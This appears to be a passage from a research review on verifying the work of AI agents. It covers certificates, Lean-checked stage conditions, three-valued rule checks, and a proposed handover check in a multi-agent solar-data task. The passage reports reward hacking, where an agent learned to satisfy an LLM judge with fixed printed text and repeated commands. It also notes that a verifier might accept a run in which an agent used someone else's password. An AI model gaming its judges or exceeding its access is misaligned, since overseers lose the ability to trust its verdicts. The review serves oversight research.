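Investigation adds much less when the verifier has only a recording. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2 percent, while a single call to the model it uses reached 87.0 percent. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA led 70.4 to 57.0 percent, but the gap shrank to 3 points when successes and failures were weighted equally. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well as VeriCUA on these hard runs. Much of investigation's benefit therefore seems to come from evidence outside the recording.

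VeriCUA does not check whether agents behave properly. Under its instructions, the route doesn't matter if the final state is right, so it could accept a run in which the searcher logged in with someone else's password.

### Verdicts that others can recheck

The method in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* produces a certificate that lists the agent's claims, the checks each one needs and the saved results. The certificate shows readers what the verifier checked, which a score such as 0.41 doesn't. One language model extracts the claims. Another writes the conditions for accepting the final result, using the task statement and information about the starting files but not the agent's work, so the agent can't narrow the task to something easier, such as passing the tests it was given.

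Other models propose, run and audit the checks. Ordinary code combines the check results, so no model can award a pass directly. If the agent's own record is the only evidence for the final result, that result stays "unverified". If a check could not run in the available environment but the others passed, the verdict is "partial".

The main test used recorded runs by single agents, five for each of 89 command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs, the method ranked a successful run first 30 times. The scoring method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* did so 24 times with the same model and about 28 times in its best published setup. This comparison favours certificates. Runs with equal verdicts tie for first place, and the method gets credit if any of them succeeded, even though someone who had to submit one would sometimes pick a failed run.

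In two of the six misses, the verifier accepted a failed run because it compared the agent's result with data the agent had produced, such as a database the agent had repaired incorrectly. In two more, it read the task too literally. For example, it rejected a correct program for importing a standard Python module because the task named only three libraries. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check. A stronger model corrected some of the verifier's other errors but repeated the mistakes about the database and the Python module.

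The certificates also exposed a program that the benchmark had wrongly accepted. The program computed eigenvectors quickly but failed on a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries differed enormously in size. The verifier found this counterexample after trying 4,083 matrices, and anyone can rerun the program on it.

The same method can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working, which raised success on three benchmarks. Of these tests, this is the closest to judging an unfinished run, but the results cover only final success, not the accuracy of the intermediate verdicts. Verification also made runs take about ten times as long, and on two benchmarks, if the agent tried to finish without a certificate, it had to continue, up to three times. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra work. A fairer comparison would also send the unassisted agent back three times, with a plain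 instruction to check its answer.

### Conditions at the end of each stage

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, make the work itself easier to check by dividing it into stages with stated goals. They use the results to train single agents on software and command-line tasks. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix.
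2. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each stage gets conditions that must hold before it starts and after it ends.
3. The agent carries out the plan.
4. A language model assigns each recorded step to a stage.
5. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and an LLM judge decides the rest. A stage earns +1 if its final conditions hold and −1 if they don't.

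Lean ensures that the answers about individual conditions combine correctly into a verdict on the stage. It can't ensure that the plan is sound, that the conditions capture it, that each step is in the right stage, or that the judge is right.

Training raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 69.6 to 77.3 percent on TerminalBench-2.1 and from 83.0 to 84.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 64.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. In a smaller comparison, the method did better than training on final outcomes alone. But it differed from that baseline in several ways, including penalties for pointless commands and how it compared runs, so the gain can't all be credited to stage conditions.

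The conditions left to the judge were easy to exploit. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties, the agent learned to satisfy the judge with routines such as printing fixed text and rereading the same files. It repeated commands 67 percent more often than the untrained model and scored 49.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0 percent with the penalties. The penalties come from exact rules, such as one that catches the third identical command in a row, so they protect only against tricks that someone has thought to list.

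The stage verdicts also contain errors. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 1,200 training runs and found mistakes in 8.0 percent of the conditions, 6.2 percent of the stage assignments and 4.8 percent of the stage verdicts. The researchers rechecked 180 of its reviews and disagreed with one. If verdict errors are independent and each run has about five stages, about 22 percent of runs would contain at least one wrong stage verdict. Training can apparently tolerate that, but the errors would mislead an overseer who halted a system at every failed stage.

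Passing most stages doesn't guarantee success either. In one failed attempt at a programming task about chess, five of the six stages passed.

Wang and colleagues did not use these conditions to control a run in progress. Doing so would require some redesign, because the model that assigns a step to a stage also reads the next step.

### When part of the state is unknown

A stage condition may depend on something nobody recorded. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) treats a run as a sequence of transitions, each made up of the state before, the actions taken and the state after. Its program checks every transition against every rule and reports true or false.

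Agents that spread news illustrate the problem of missing information. Under the first set of rules, a run is invalid if an agent who knows the truth shares a lie. The second set applies this rule only to informed agents who feel no conflict between their beliefs and actions, so the same action becomes valid once the record shows that the agent is conflicted.

However, a rule applies only if the record contains everything in its precondition. If the record shows that the agent is informed but not whether it is conflicted, the second version of the rule doesn't apply, and the program counts the transition as valid under that rule. In the solar run, a rule against using tables of total capacity would pass any table whose contents nobody had described. Requiring proof that the table covers additions in 2024 would be safer, but the overseer still couldn't tell from a true-or-false answer whether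 the table is wrong or just undocumented.

A third answer, "unknown", solves this. Someone can often resolve it at once by finding the missing page, unlike a runtime monitor's inconclusive verdict.

The evaluation consists of these two invented examples, each with a single transition, and a timing test in which running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transitions. It involved no language-model agents and gives no evidence of accuracy in practice.

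### One handover in the solar run

| Method | Difficulty it addresses | Tested on unfinished runs? | Tested on multi-agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | The record does not show the computer's real state | No | No |
| VeriCUA | The same, and verdicts without enough evidence | No | No |
| *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, after the run | A convincing record can hide a wrong result | No | No |
| *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, during the run | Later work can build on a false claim | Yes, but only for its effect on final success | No |
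| Lean4AgenticRL | The final outcome does not show which stage failed | No, it judges the stages afterwards | No |
| Pipelines by Mendez and Brännström | Exact rules need a record of changing states | No | Only an invented example without language models |

Since none of these tests covers an unfinished run by several language-model agents, the following handover is a proposal. The searcher sends the writer three things:

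- **a claim:** "This table gives the solar capacity that each country added in 2024."
- **the evidence:** a saved copy of every source page, with the row and column of each figure.
- **a request:** permission for the writer to start.

The browser software should save the pages, because a copy typed out by the searcher would be another claim to check. A verifier checks three conditions before the writer starts. The table shows its verdicts in two versions of the run.

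| Condition | Who checks it | All pages saved | Source page missing for two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches the cited cell | A program | Met | Unknown |
| Every cited column gives capacity added in 2024 | An LLM judge that must quote the heading | Unmet: the heading for two countries is "cumulative capacity" | Unknown |
| Every country on the planner's list has a figure | A program | Met | Met |

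When all the pages are saved, the verifier catches the error that spoiled the original run. The searcher gets the quoted heading and corrects two rows before the writer names a winner. If the page needed to check the figures in those rows is missing, the verifier has the searcher fetch it again while the writer waits.

Now suppose the planner listed only the members of the European Union, although the question was about Europe. Once the searcher corrects the two rows, every condition passes, but the writer could still name the wrong country. The third condition can't reveal the mistake because it relies on the planner's list. Another model could write a condition from the original question without seeing the plan, as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* does for final results. That might catch the missing countries, if the model interprets "Europe" correctly.

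### Objections and replies

A specification can omit what matters, as the planner's list does. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* uses a critic to look for such gaps. The critic tries to describe a result that would meet every condition but fail the task, or one that would complete the task but break a condition. If it finds one, another model revises the conditions. If the problem remains after four rounds, the claim stays unverified. The critic is also a language model, and it did not prevent the two over-literal rejections.

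Checks also take time and tokens. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per phone task, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for an automatically written test script. On recordings it used 150,000 to 378,000 tokens, while three simpler judges together used at most 61,000. Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to filtering finished runs and assigning rewards than to interactive use. Certificates took tens of minutes for runs that had taken about three minutes.

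VAGEN reduces the effort by starting with the evidence that is easiest to gather, and VeriCUA can reuse its checks when a task repeats. In a live system, it would make sense to run exact checks at every handover and send an investigator only when a check fails or returns "unknown", though none of these studies tested this.

A verifier with access to the environment can disturb it. While checking the Do Not Disturb setting, VAGEN opened the wrong menu and had to close it. That was harmless because the agent had finished, but an agent that was still working might have clicked on the wrong thing. Cui and colleagues recommend an isolated environment with limited permissions. They also tested telling the verifier not to change anything, backed by a second model's review, and accuracy was slightly higher with these restrictions.

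VeriCUA protects the running system more strictly. It can use only a fixed list of read commands, and it compares the stored data before and after each check. On the phone tasks it worked from a saved snapshot, which took about 15 seconds to restore. A snapshot protects the running system but goes out of date as the agents keep working. With several agents, it also has to be a consistent cut.

Finally, open-ended work has few conditions that a program can check exactly, and whether a report is persuasive or a research question worthwhile is not among them. Wang and colleagues leave such conditions to a judge. Cui and colleagues note that exact scripts can be wrong too, because they reject valid solutions their writers did not foresee. A program can still check some claims in a report, such as whether each quotation appears in the cited source. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* gives a separate verdict,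 "supported", to results that rest partly on weaker evidence, and lists the assumptions on the certificate. An overseer can then decide whether those assumptions are acceptable for the task.
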